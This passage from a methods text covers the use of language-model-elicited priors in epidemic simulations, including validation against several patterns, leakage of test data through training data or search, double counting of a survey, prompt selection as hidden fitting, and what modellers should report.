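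Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, illustrate why checking a simulation against one pattern is not enough. They simulated about 12,000 people leaving a graduation ceremony and compared the result with video from two years. They measured how many people were present over time, where they were and which way they walked, and scored each pattern by the year with the worse match. Adding decisions by a language model improved the match for walking direction but worsened it for the other two patterns, so a check on direction alone would have made this version look like a success. A later version recovered most of the loss.

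Zhao and colleagues also limited every parameter to a range that they could justify from earlier research or from measurements independent of the three test patterns. These limits keep a simulation from fitting the data with absurd values. If the best-fitting values are at a limit, the simulation may lack a necessary mechanism. In the town, a fitted $c$ at the edge of the elicited prior could also mean that a mechanism is missing, but the prior could equally be wrong.

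### Validation data that are not independent

All these tests assume that the prior was formed without the test data, which is hard to ensure with a language model. If a survey of isolation was in the training data, the language model may do well on seed questions taken from it, the conformal correction will be too small for unfamiliar questions, and the conflict test will show excellent agreement between the prior and the survey. Neither the performance on seed questions nor the agreement would carry over to a new disease.

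Figures published after the training data end are safer, but a language model with web search can still find them, so the modeller should turn search off for seed questions. A tool like Distribird works by searching, but it records its sources, so the modeller can check whether the validation study is among them and, if it is, refit the prior without it.

Using the same data in the prior and the fit makes the result look too certain. Suppose a published survey found that 35 of 100 people isolated, and the language model reproduces this result as Beta(35, 65). If the modeller updates this prior with the same survey, the posterior is Beta(70, 130). Its 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.42, while the survey alone supports 0.26 to 0.44. The interval is almost 30% narrower, although no new data have been collected. The conflict test cannot detect this mistake, because a prior made from the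 data agrees with them by construction.

A modeller who tries ten prompts and keeps the one whose simulated epidemic best matches the admissions data has fitted the prompt to those data. The match is then no longer a test, even if the language model never saw the data. Zou and Liu designed their all-or-nothing rule after looking at six benchmarks and fixed it before collecting any external datasets. The rule had worked well on the six benchmarks, and its failures appeared only on the external datasets. A modeller using an elicited prior can likewise fix the prompt, the language model, the method of combining answers and the discount before looking at the validation data.

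### What remains without data, and what to report

For a new disease there may be no survey, no case counts and no closely related disease to learn from. The modeller can still look for published values, score the language model on related questions, widen the interval and inspect the simulated epidemics, but none of these steps can confirm the centre of the prior. The most useful result may then be the value of $c$ at which the decision changes, because finding it does not require a prior. In the town with $R_0 = 2$, large outbreaks become possible when fewer than half of infected people isolate. A health department can discuss whether that is likely without agreeing on a best guess.

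If the department needs a probability, its decision can depend on the width of the prior. Suppose extra hospital beds are worth their cost if the chance of a large outbreak is above 25%. Beta(55, 45) gives a chance of 16%, the robust mixture 23% and Beta(5.5, 4.5) 37%. The department would buy the beds only under the last prior, even though all three started from the same best guess. Because the widths that language models give are unreliable, the department should see all three figures. It can also plan a small survey of the first patients and decide in advance which result would make it abandon the prior.

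A reader can judge an elicited prior only if the modeller reports how it was obtained. Under TRACE, the documentation standard that Schulze and colleagues use, modellers report the sources and quality of the data behind each parameter, how much fitting was needed to match observations, and the comparison with independent data. Penn's package produces a similar report for clinical trials, with the prior, the conflict measures and the results under alternative priors. Penn wrote the package partly in response to 2026 draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which says companies should show that their conclusions hold under other reasonable priors.

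For a language model, the report should add the model's name and version, the date, the full prompt, any search tools and every answer, including those the modeller rejected. It should give the seed questions with their scores, the discount and the reason for it, and say whether the modeller chose the discount before or after seeing the data. It should also give the simulation's main results under both the elicited prior and a much wider one. For the town, with the survey of 100 people, the report would show a forecast of 18% infected next to one of 39%.
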